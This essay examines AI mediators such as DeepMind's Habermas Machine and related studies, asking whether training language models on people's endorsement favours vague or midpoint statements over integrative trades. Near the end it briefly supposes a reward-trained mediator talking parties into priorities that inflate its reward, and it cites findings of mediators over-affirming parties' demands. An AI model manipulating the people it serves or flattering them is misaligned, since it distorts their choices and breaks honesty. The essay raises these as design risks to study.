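In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) defend the use of rankings. Adding up ratings assumes that we can compare how strongly different people feel, and it may reward people who exaggerate. Adding up negotiators' points has the same two problems. Rankings reduce both problems, but they leave out how much each person cares, which a mediator needs to know to find trades.

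### Comparison with human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, of whom 439 took part in the comparison with human mediators. That comparison used 75 groups of six, and in each group one randomly chosen member acted as mediator. The mediators received instructions and some practice, and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the Habermas Machine.

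Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher for quality. The difference was too large to be due to chance, but it was modest, and professional mediators might have done better. The machine took seconds to write a statement, while people needed several minutes.

The machine's statements were also a fifth longer, at 126 words on average compared with 105, and people tended to rate longer statements differently from shorter ones. To separate the two effects, the researchers used a statistical model that included both the writer and the length. In simplified form:

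endorsement = a + b × machine + c × length

Here *machine* is 1 for the machine's statements and 0 for the mediators', so b is the machine's advantage when the two statements are the same length. The advantage in endorsement ratings remained after this correction for length, but the main article doesn't report a corrected result for the rankings behind the 56 per cent figure. The correction also doesn't account for other differences in style, such as fluency.

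The human mediators had no critique round. They wrote one statement from the opinions, and the group compared it with the machine's first attempt. This kept the comparison even, but it left out the stage in which a mediator hears objections to a proposal and revises it, so we don't know whether the machine or a person makes better use of them.

The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, more logical and better at capturing the majority's view. They also thought the human mediators' statements were more likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. But the outsiders saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. (The paper's one-page summary does list fairness among the machine's advantages, which the detailed results don't support.)

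A statement can win more endorsement from a group of five by expressing the view of four members more eloquently, without offering the fifth anything new, so higher endorsement does not necessarily mean that the group has found an integrative solution.

### Critiques and revised statements

Another 1,692 people went through the whole process in three experiments. They preferred the revised statement to the original in 68, 64 and 66 per cent of comparisons.

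Tessler and colleagues tested whether people prefer a revised statement simply because they have put work into it. Another 245 people all wrote critiques and then ranked new statements, some from a version of the machine that had read the critiques and some from a version that had not. They preferred the statements based on the critiques, so the content of the critiques evidently improved the text.

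The cycle of draft, objection and new draft resembles the single-text mediation that Klein and colleagues simulated. However, their simulated parties could only vote, while the Habermas Machine's participants wrote what they disliked. One written objection can rule out many drafts at once, which may be why a single round of critiques produced a clear improvement.

### Whether groups became less divided

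Participants rated their position on each question before and after deliberating. The researchers measured a group's unity by subtracting the percentage on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side:

group agreement = |% who agree − % who disagree|

After people used the Habermas Machine, group agreement rose by about eight points on average. A group of five has a group agreement of 20 points when it splits three to two and 60 when it splits four to one, so one person joining the majority adds 40 points. The average rise is therefore equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five discussions. In the first of the three experiments, the share of discussions in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

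Reading other people's opinions didn't have this effect. In a separate experiment, 372 people rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement, and group agreement did not change. The effect may not depend on AI, because groups also converged in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. The researchers suggest that caucus mediation itself may be the cause.

Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent of rounds and had not changed in 60 per cent. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. That is a strong result for a text that also had to suit four other people, although a polished 126-word statement has an advantage over a paragraph written in five minutes.

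The machine produced similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

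In these cases people changed what they wanted, which is closer to the older, broader sense of integration than to the modern one. A points formula based on their original preferences would miss this change. Whether the change is a benefit depends on whether people learned something from the other side's reasons or just went along with a well-written text.

### How much the minority counts

Tessler and colleagues used text embeddings to check whether the machine ignored minorities. An embedding represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, in this case 768. For each question, the researchers drew a line between the embeddings of two sentences, one agreeing with the proposal and one disagreeing, and measured where each opinion and group statement fell along it. People's written opinions fell roughly where their own ratings would suggest, with a correlation of 0.64.

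They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each statement:

statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

The first statements gave minorities an average weight of 0.29, in proportion to their average share of the groups, which was 29 per cent. If the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, this weight puts a statement at 0.42. In the revised statements the weight rose to 0.36, which would move the statement to 0.28, so critiques evidently gave the minority some extra influence. When people later changed their minds, however, they more often moved towards the majority.

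The same analysis found that 96 per cent of statements fell within the range of the group's opinions, which Tessler and colleagues describe as a compromise. This finding is less informative than it seems, because a statement falls outside the range only if it is more extreme than every member's opinion, and a system that seeks endorsement is unlikely to write one.

The analysis also can't distinguish a compromise from an integrative solution, because it measures everything along one line. On a line from "open the window" to "keep it shut", Follett's integrative solution of opening the window in the next room would probably fall somewhere in the middle, and so would the compromise of leaving the first window half open. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, since common ground often combines ideas in new ways that go beyond an average of the original opinions.

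### What kind of agreement this is

People who use the Habermas Machine agree on the wording of a statement without settling terms or having to pay for what it recommends. For example, someone can endorse a higher minimum wage without finding the money for it. A high endorsement rating therefore shows that people agree with the statement, but it doesn't show what they would give up to see it carried out.

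The task also leaves almost no room for logrolling. Groups discussed three questions in about an hour, but they finished each one before starting the next. Suppose half of a political party's members strongly support lowering the voting age and mildly oppose a tax on sugary drinks, while the other half strongly support the tax and mildly oppose lowering the voting age. If the party writes its manifesto one question at a time, it may end up with a lower voting age for local elections only and a small tax on the sweetest drinks. Both halves would probably prefer a manifesto with both policies in full.

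The Habermas Machine could not propose that trade, because it considers one question at a time and receives only opinions and critiques. Participants did rate how important each question was to them, before and after the discussions, and a modified system could use these ratings to look for packages. But participants would also have to rate the whole manifesto and say whether they would accept it, because getting their way on the voting age is no reason to say they personally agree with a statement about sugar taxes.

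Bridging is possible, however, because a model can add a new option to a statement. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes an example from the paper's supplementary materials in which five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning first statement was mainly against compulsion, but it also proposed that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without coercion, which no participant had mentioned. Four of the five ended up opposed to fining people who don't vote.

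This proposal has the form of a bridging solution, though the explainer calls it a novel compromise. If supporters of compulsory voting mainly want higher turnout and opponents mainly dislike coercion, it addresses both interests. The obvious compromise would have been to halve the fine. But the group did not have to decide how much to spend or what to do if turnout stayed low. In a real negotiation, a supporter of compulsory voting would ask about both before giving up the fines.

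One example doesn't show how often the machine does this. DeepMind has published the data from its experiments, so researchers could compare the opinions in each round with the winning statement and count the proposals in it that no member had made. They could then check whether people on both sides endorsed these statements more than statements that only combined existing views. This would be an easy way to test whether the system invents options or mostly finds a position between the ones it receives.

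The machine is at a disadvantage here because it never asks questions. Participants usually gave reasons for their opinions, so it had some information about their interests, but it couldn't ask a supporter of compulsory voting whether low turnout was the real concern. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that future systems could ask clarifying questions and propose concrete plans that nobody in the group had thought of.

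### What "common ground" can mean

The term "common ground" comes from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe several forms it could take in a deliberation. The Habermas Machine mostly writes statements of shared belief, in the form "We believe that…". A mediator could instead map the disagreement by stating which points the group agrees on and which it doesn't. People might also reach a meta-consensus, in which they accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, even though they don't all agree with it.

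Endorsement ratings can blur these differences. Suppose a statement reads, "We all want safe roads, but some of us would lower the speed limit and others would not." Everybody in the group could give this the highest rating, because it is true, and they would be no closer to choosing a speed limit. Tessler and colleagues also note that people may endorse a statement because they think it came from a fair process, not because it matches their view. (The worry that training for endorsement favours bland wording is a separate matter.)

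Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system's design overstates how desirable agreement is, confines participation to private writing, and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critiques of this kind and concludes that endorsement is not enough to measure the quality of a deliberation. People must also be able to trace how the system used their contributions and to challenge the result. That would help in a negotiation too, since a party who can see that the mediator misread its interests can correct the mistake before it affects the terms.

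A map of the disagreement may be more useful to negotiators than a shared statement, because it shows which points are settled and which they still have to bargain over. If it also recorded how much each open point mattered to each side, a mediator could use it to look for trades. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe common ground as a possible first step towards negotiation or a decision, and say that the system's outputs should be proposals for people to accept or reject.

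They also suggest, more speculatively, that a similar system could help parties or countries negotiate the text of a law or treaty. The 2024 paper lists contract negotiations and conflict resolution among the possible uses. The experiments don't show that the method would work in these settings, because participants had no stake in the wording and therefore had little reason to misstate their views. Each side in a treaty negotiation would have an obvious reason to misstate its views.

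A system that averaged the opinions would reward exaggeration, just as splitting the difference does. The simulated election should limit this, because the reward model would predict that the other members prefer drafts closer to their own views. But the model would also use the exaggerated opinion to predict how the person who wrote it would vote. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say the system assumes people are sincere, and that researchers still need to find out how participants might manipulate it and how to encourage them to be truthful.

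## Whether training for consensus rewards bland averaging

A language model that learns from people's endorsement may learn that a bland statement is the safest one to write. The argument for this has four premises:

- Developers train the model to write statements that people will endorse.
- People object least to vague wording and to positions in the middle.
- The training has no penalty for vagueness or for overlooking a better solution.
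- A high endorsement rating doesn't show whether a solution is integrative.

The first premise is true of the Habermas Machine, which was trained on statements that earlier participants had rated highly and uses predicted rankings to choose among its drafts. The other premises hold only under some conditions.

Bland averaging also covers two different faults. A mediator who splits the difference gives a definite answer, but in the wrong place. A vague mediator gives no answer. Suppose five residents are discussing speed limits in their town. Three want 20 miles per hour everywhere, and two want to keep the limit at 30. They rate five possible statements from 1 to 7:

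| Statement | Each of the three | Each of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 everywhere | 7 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 30 everywhere | 1 | 7 | 3.4 |
| 25 everywhere | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| "Speed limits should balance safety and convenience" | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 20 near schools and shops, 30 on main roads | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

Among the first four statements, the vague one has the highest average rating, so a reward based on average ratings will favour it unless the model also writes the detailed plan, which is rated higher. Training for endorsement therefore makes a model bland mainly when the model rarely finds a good solution or when whoever judges its drafts fails to recognise one.

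How people express their endorsement also matters. The two bakers with opposite priorities both do better by trading the oven for the storeroom than by splitting everything. They would rank the trade first if they saw both agreements and answered honestly. But if they only say whether they would accept each one, both agreements get two acceptances, so training on acceptance alone rewards a model no more for the trade than for the split.

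### When the midpoint is right

In the bakers' example, half of the oven time is worth half of the oven's points. In many political disputes, people hardly mind a small departure from what they want but strongly dislike a large one. We can represent this by making the loss grow with the square of the distance:

points = 100 × [w(1 − d₁²) + (1 − w)(1 − d₂²)]

Here w is the weight a party gives to the issue it cares about more. The distances d₁ and d₂ run from 0 (the party gets exactly what it wants on that issue) to 1 (the other party does). If two parties have opposite priorities, each gets:

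| Agreement | Weights 80/20 | Weights 70/30 | Weights 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve both issues | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Full trade | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| Weighted partial trade | 84 | 79 | 75 |

In the weighted partial trade, each party gets most of what it wants on its main issue. With weights of 80/20, the outcome on each issue is a fifth of the way from the position of the party that cares more about it to the other party's position. Each party concedes a little on its main issue and avoids the worst outcome on the other.

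The full trade does worse than halving whenever the main issue has a weight below 75, so a mediator can also trade too much. The best trade beats halving by 100 × (w − ½)² points, where w is the main issue's weight as a fraction. That is 9 points at 80/20, 4 at 70/30 and 1 at 60/40. With the bakers' original formula, a full trade at 80/20 gained each of them 30 points. Averaging is therefore a much smaller mistake when people mainly want to avoid extremes, and it isn't a mistake when neither issue matters more to one side than to the other.

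Halving is also a sensible precaution when the mediator doesn't know the parties' priorities. If it makes the weighted trade at 80/20 but has the priorities backwards, each party gets 48 points. The trade beats halving on average only if the mediator is more than 75 per cent sure it has the priorities the right way round. A less confident mediator should make a smaller trade or, better, ask another question.

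The midpoint is a poor choice when people would prefer either extreme to it. If one friend wants a holiday on the coast and the other wants one in the mountains, neither wants a town halfway between. They would do better to go to the coast this year and the mountains next year.

### Whether vague wording wins support

The closest thing to an experiment on this incentive used people instead of a model in training. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) asked 44 American university students to write policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favour domestic applicants. GPT-4.1 used interview transcripts from 90 people to predict how much each of them would support a policy. The students could see the predicted support and revise their wording as often as they liked. Those whose policies won the most support received a $50 bonus.

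Half of this setup resembles model training, because the students tried to raise a score that a language model produced. Some of them could also click on each interviewee to hear recordings that explained their views, while the others saw only how support was distributed.

Predicted support rose from about 50 per cent to between 70 and 75 per cent in both groups, but the students who heard people's reasons wrote better policies. Ravi and colleagues measured quality as follows:

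quality = validity × (specificity/3 + justification/2 + acknowledgement)/3

Validity is scored 1 for a genuine policy and 0 for nonsense, specificity from 0 to 3, justification from 0 to 2, and acknowledgement of other perspectives 0 or 1. For specificity, "Hiring should be fair to everyone" scores 0, while a policy that raises the wage to $18, specifies a tax to fund it and adds stipends for small businesses scores 3. Average quality was 0.46 for students who heard the reasons and 0.35 for the others, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

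According to the scoring instructions, an ambiguous statement such as "the wage should be fair" may have high support and low quality. The results only partly support this assumption. The two groups' policies were about equally specific, at 1.68 and 1.57 out of 3. Roughly four-fifths of the difference in quality came from acknowledgement, which policies earned by accommodating competing concerns, for example with help for small businesses. The experiment therefore shows that predicted support can fail to reflect whether a policy accommodates the other side, but it doesn't show that the vaguest policies won.

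Interviews with 12 of the students provide more direct evidence of vagueness. One who had seen only the distribution described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Even a student who had heard people's reasons concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". Another added a subsidy for small businesses, a term that might bridge two interests, and found that the predictions hardly changed. Training a model on those predictions would do little to reward it for keeping the subsidy. But the 90 interviewees never rated the policies, and their ratings might have changed more than GPT-4.1's predictions did.

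Language models do seem to be too generous to generic statements. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, used GPT-4o to predict how well a statement would suit someone, given what that person had written. They observed that such models tend to rate short, generic statements more favourably, and corrected for this with a penalty:

score = agreement − (6 − specificity)/5

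Agreement and specificity ratings both run from 1 to 6. A generic statement rated 5.5 on agreement and 1 on specificity scores 4.5. A detailed statement rated 5 on both scores 4.8, so it ranks higher despite its lower agreement.

Boehmer and colleagues also told the model to write "a short, strong opinion" with a high level of detail, and to avoid summary-style language or lists of viewpoints. They could ask for strong opinions because their system produces a slate of statements representing different groups, so no single statement has to suit everybody. Even so, one slate of 14 statements about a contraceptive pill included the single word "Disappointing" and two statements that differed only in whether the side effects "settle down" or "subside".

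The penalty would help a mediator less than it seems, because specificity is measured here by how many of a person's own details appear in the statement. An option that nobody had mentioned would get no credit for being precise.

Vagueness can also come from the way a model chooses words. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, point out that a system looking for the most agreeable next word may pick uninformative words to avoid commitment. In the speed-limit example, two residents would object to a sentence that begins "We should lower the limit", but might accept it if it continued "near schools and shops, and keep it at 30 on main roads". A system that looks only one word ahead never reaches the second part. Klein and colleagues found a similar problem with contracts, where a mediator sometimes had to pass through a bad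 draft to reach a good one.

The best evidence against the charge of vagueness comes from the Habermas Machine's experiments, in which outsiders found its statements clearer and more informative than those of human mediators. Training for endorsement evidently didn't make the statements empty. However, the human mediators also earned a bonus for statements that the group preferred, so they had the same incentive to be vague. A statement can also be informative about people's reasons without recommending anything definite. And the ratings don't measure whether a statement splits the difference, since a compromise like "25 everywhere" can be clear.

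### Scores that reward the midpoint

Some measures of consensus favour averaging by construction. In *From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025), 30 Greek students discussed questions about health, education, water and climate in pairs, over 75 sessions. A language model read their opinions and proposed a consensus text. If either student rejected it, the model asked why, chose one of five strategies and tried again. One strategy was to suggest "potential compromises or middle-ground solutions", but none was to look for a trade or a new option.

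The researchers scored each model by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a student's first opinion and the text the pair finally accepted. ChatGPT 4.0 averaged 0.70, AI21's Jamba 0.61 and Mistral Large 2 0.58, and the researchers concluded that ChatGPT was the most effective facilitator.

If a and b are the embeddings of two opinions, both scaled to length 1, the text with the highest total similarity to them has the embedding

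(a + b)/|a + b|

which points in the direction of their average. If the two opinions have a similarity of 0, this text has a similarity of 0.71 to each. Now suppose that a mediator combines the average in equal measure with a new idea unrelated to either opinion. The similarity falls to 0.50, however good the idea is. The half-baked loaves would cost a mediator points because neither baker had mentioned them.

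This doesn't show that ChatGPT averaged the students' opinions, because the students decided which texts to accept and the researchers calculated the similarity afterwards. The researchers also acknowledge that the similarity score may not capture the qualitative side of agreement. The danger is that a developer might use such a score as a reward. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles describe an earlier framework by Ding and Ito for fine-tuning language models to find agreement, which scores candidate agreements by semantic similarity. A reward based on ProMediate's agreement score would have a similar bias, because that score counts openness to compromise as agreement.

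### Protecting people from statements they dislike

The Habermas Machine's voting rule doesn't take into account how strongly people object. In the speed-limit example, it would avoid a bland result by overruling the minority, since "20 everywhere" beats even the detailed plan by three votes to two.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose a rule that gives minorities more protection. They use the proportional veto core, an idea that Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition can block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives:

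share of alternatives they all prefer > 1 − coalition's share of the voters

To block a statement, a coalition of 30 per cent of the voters needs to agree on more than 70 per cent of the alternatives. The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block.

Suppose the residents have only the first four statements. The two who want to keep 30 are 40 per cent of the group. They can block "20 everywhere" because they prefer the other three statements to it, and those are 75 per cent of the statements, more than the 60 per cent they need. The other three residents can block "30 everywhere" in the same way. All five prefer the vague statement to "25 everywhere", so they can block that too, which leaves only the vague statement.

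If we add the detailed plan, all five residents prefer it to the vague statement, so they can block the vague one. The plan is then the only statement in the core. The veto therefore favours neutral wording when nothing better is available, but not over a solution that everybody prefers.

A language model can write an unlimited number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues measure the share of alternatives by how likely the model is to write each one, and allow a margin of error, ε. To block a statement, a coalition must prefer a share of alternatives that exceeds the usual threshold by more than ε. This margin can prevent a bland statement from being blocked. If the model writes the detailed plan in 2 per cent of its drafts and ε is 5 per cent, the group can't use the plan to block the vague statement, even if everyone prefers the plan.

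The smallest margin at which nobody can block a statement is its critical ε, and lower is better. Chooi and colleagues tested several methods on six political topics. GPT-5-mini played 100 voters with different backgrounds and wrote a statement for each. The methods saw only 20 voters or statements, or both, but the researchers scored the results against all 100. For abortion, the average critical ε was:

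| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto procedure | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model that saw 20 voters' backgrounds | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Model that saw 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model that saw only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The veto procedure chooses among existing statements by having voters strike out the ones they like least. It did very well with both groups. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, averaged 0.0108 for abortion with mixed voters, more than ten times the veto procedure's average.

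The most interesting evidence about blandness comes from the model that was given only the topic. With mixed voters, it did better on the other five topics than the model that was given 20 statements. It had no information about the group's views, yet few coalitions could block what it wrote. We would expect this if a stock answer from the political centre is hard to object to.

On abortion and the environment, the same approach did worse with conservative voters than a random statement. Chooi and colleagues had expected models to do poorly with such groups because their training aligns them with the general population. A model may therefore be averaging the general population's views instead of the voters'. Giving the model more information about the voters reduced the problem for abortion but did not remove it.

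We can't tell from the experiment whether the unblockable statements were vague, because its main results include no measure of specificity. The voters were also simulated. A critical ε of zero shows only that no coalition can block a statement, which may be true of both a platitude and an excellent plan. Chooi and colleagues suggest breaking such ties with a Borda count, which gives a statement more points the higher people rank it. In the speed-limit example, this would favour the detailed plan, provided the model had written it.

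### Whether models write enough different drafts

A reward can only reinforce something that the model writes at least occasionally. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of producing an integrative solution each time it drafts a statement. The chance of finding at least one among the Habermas Machine's 16 drafts is

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28 per cent

If each draft has a 5 per cent chance of containing an integrative solution, the chance that at least one of 16 drafts contains one is 56 per cent. This assumes that the drafts are independent. If the model keeps writing almost the same statement, 16 drafts may be little better than one, and even the best voting rule won't help.

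*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a warning by Christoph Riedl and David De Cremer that AI support for groups can make ideas more alike. Mediation plausibly carries the same risk, but the warning isn't a measurement of how varied a mediator's proposals are. Chooi and colleagues got varied statements by asking the model to write from a different person's point of view each time. A mediator could similarly draft one package for each interest it has discovered, or ask for several proposals that rely on different trades.

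Training could make bland averaging worse. If people usually reward safe statements, the model will write them more often and try other ideas less. A developer can check for this by comparing the number of distinct proposals before and after training and counting how many include a term that no party had suggested.

### Whether consensus is the right aim

Some critics would object to training for consensus even if the model wrote definite, popular statements. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe (2025) argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion. On Volpe's reading, the philosopher Habermas treated a kind of consensus as something people need before they can deliberate, and never said that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus.

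This is a good reason not to judge a political discussion by how far people's opinions converge. A group may learn more from finding out exactly why it disagrees. The objection is weaker for mediation, because a buyer and a seller who fail to agree may both end up worse off. They usually want an agreement and need to decide which one.

Designers of these systems have also limited the statements' role. Blair and Larson say that people should use their system's outputs to think together, not as binding decisions. Ravi and colleagues have users write the policies themselves, while the AI presents other people's reasons. Neither approach prevents bland statements, but they do less harm when a group is free to reject or rewrite them.

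### Other training targets

The speed-limit example shows how much the target matters. The table shows which statement wins under each of six rules, first with only the model's first four statements and then with its detailed plan added. The Nash product here is calculated by subtracting the minimum rating of 1 from each resident's rating and multiplying the results.

| Rule | First four statements | With the detailed plan |
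|---|---|---|
| Highest average rating | Vague statement | Detailed plan |
| Best result for the worst-off resident | Vague statement | Detailed plan |
| Nash product | Vague statement | Detailed plan |
| Proportional veto core | Vague statement | Detailed plan |
| Majority vote between pairs | 20 everywhere | 20 everywhere |
| Average rating, minus a point for vagueness | 20 everywhere | Detailed plan |

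A penalty for vagueness stops the platitude from winning, but if the plan is not among the candidate statements, the majority's demand wins instead. A developer who adds such a penalty should therefore also protect the minority, for example by rejecting any statement that someone rates below 4. With only the first four statements, "25 everywhere" would then tie with the platitude at 4.0. A slightly larger penalty would make the winner "25 everywhere", which is at least a definite compromise.

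Blair and Larson tested the worst-off target by searching for a good statement as the model wrote it, without training a new model. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with each person's opinion and measured how surprising a statement was to the model under that prompt. This measure, called perplexity, is

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of each word or word fragment)

The group's score is the highest perplexity among its members, and lower is better. A search that kept four promising partial drafts at a time averaged 2.87 on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. Choosing the best of four ordinary drafts averaged 6.35, and the Habermas Machine's original statements averaged 15.69.

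The gap between 2.87 and 6.35 suggests that searching while writing a statement can improve it for the person it suits least, by Llama's scores. The comparison with the Habermas Machine is less fair, because a different model wrote those statements and Llama would tend to assign lower perplexity to its own phrasing. Scoring by perplexity may also favor bland statements, since common phrases are easy to predict whatever someone's opinion is. When Blair and Larson compared Llama's scores with 42 people's real ratings of statements about abortion, they described the correlation as somewhat low.

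They also used the Nash product, but to choose a lottery over statements instead of a single statement. In a test with 81 artificial statements, no coalition could use its share of the probability to get a better lottery for its members, as the theory predicts. A lottery can avoid averaging altogether. Suppose two people each value their own favourite statement at 1, the other's favourite at 0, and a vague statement at 0.4. A coin toss between the two favourites gives each person an expected 0.5, so it has a higher Nash product than the vague statement. People might accept a lottery to set the order of items on an agenda, but probably not to decide a national law on abortion.

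*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes adding other goals to endorsement:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well a statement represents each cluster of opinions, diversity gives extra weight to minority clusters, and erasure penalizes leaving out important criticisms. Participants' representatives would help set bounds on the four weights beforehand. Each statement would also have to name a conflict of values that remains unresolved. The proposal is a blueprint without test results. It would make a minority harder to ignore, but "some of us want 20 and others want 30" would score well on coverage and still leave the limit undecided.

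For disputes with several issues, the most direct training target is the agreement's value to the parties, measured by joint points or the Nash product. But a mediator that is rewarded on either measure and learns the parties' priorities through conversation might raise its reward by talking them into priorities that make its proposed trade look better. The developer should therefore collect each party's priorities separately, before the mediator speaks to anyone.

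### A direct test of the charge

Testing this charge requires comparing two mediators that differ only in their reward, which none of these experiments does. A developer could train two copies of the same model on the same simulated disputes. One copy would get a reward when the parties endorse its proposal, while the other would get a reward equal to the Nash product of the parties' points. Neither copy would see the points during the conversation. The test should also include the untrained model, because both kinds of training might make it worse.

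The disputes should vary in how much the parties can gain by trading. In some, the parties would rank the issues in opposite order. In others, they would rank them the same way or have only one issue, so the midpoint would be as good as any other listed option. A third group would need an option that nobody had listed, such as returning the jersey. If training for endorsement causes averaging, the two copies should perform about equally when there is nothing to trade, and the gap between them should widen as the possible gains increase.

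The final test should use people, since a simulated party may share the trained models' bias towards generic wording. Each pair would talk to one randomly chosen mediator. The researchers would give the other copy the transcript up to the first proposal and have it write its own. Each party would privately value both proposals without knowing which mediator wrote them. If the difference in joint points between the two proposals had a standard deviation of 30, about 200 pairs would give 80 per cent power to detect an average difference of 6 points.

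Joint points alone would not distinguish splitting the difference from vagueness. To detect splitting the difference, the researchers should count how many terms fall at the midpoint when a trade would have made both parties better off. To detect vagueness, they could ask two outsiders to work out separately what the agreement requires of each party, then count the terms on which the outsiders disagree. The researchers should also record how often each mediator tells a party that its demands are reasonable, given the over-affirmation that Bergen and Kraus found.

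The endorsement-trained copy might do just as well. People in a dispute know their own priorities, so they may rate a good trade higher than an even split, which would teach the model to look for trades. To find out whether this depends on the form of the feedback, the developer could train another copy on acceptance alone. If that copy proposed even splits while the copy trained on ratings found trades, developers could fix much of the problem by asking people how much they like a proposal, and showing them an alternative, instead of asking only whether they agree.
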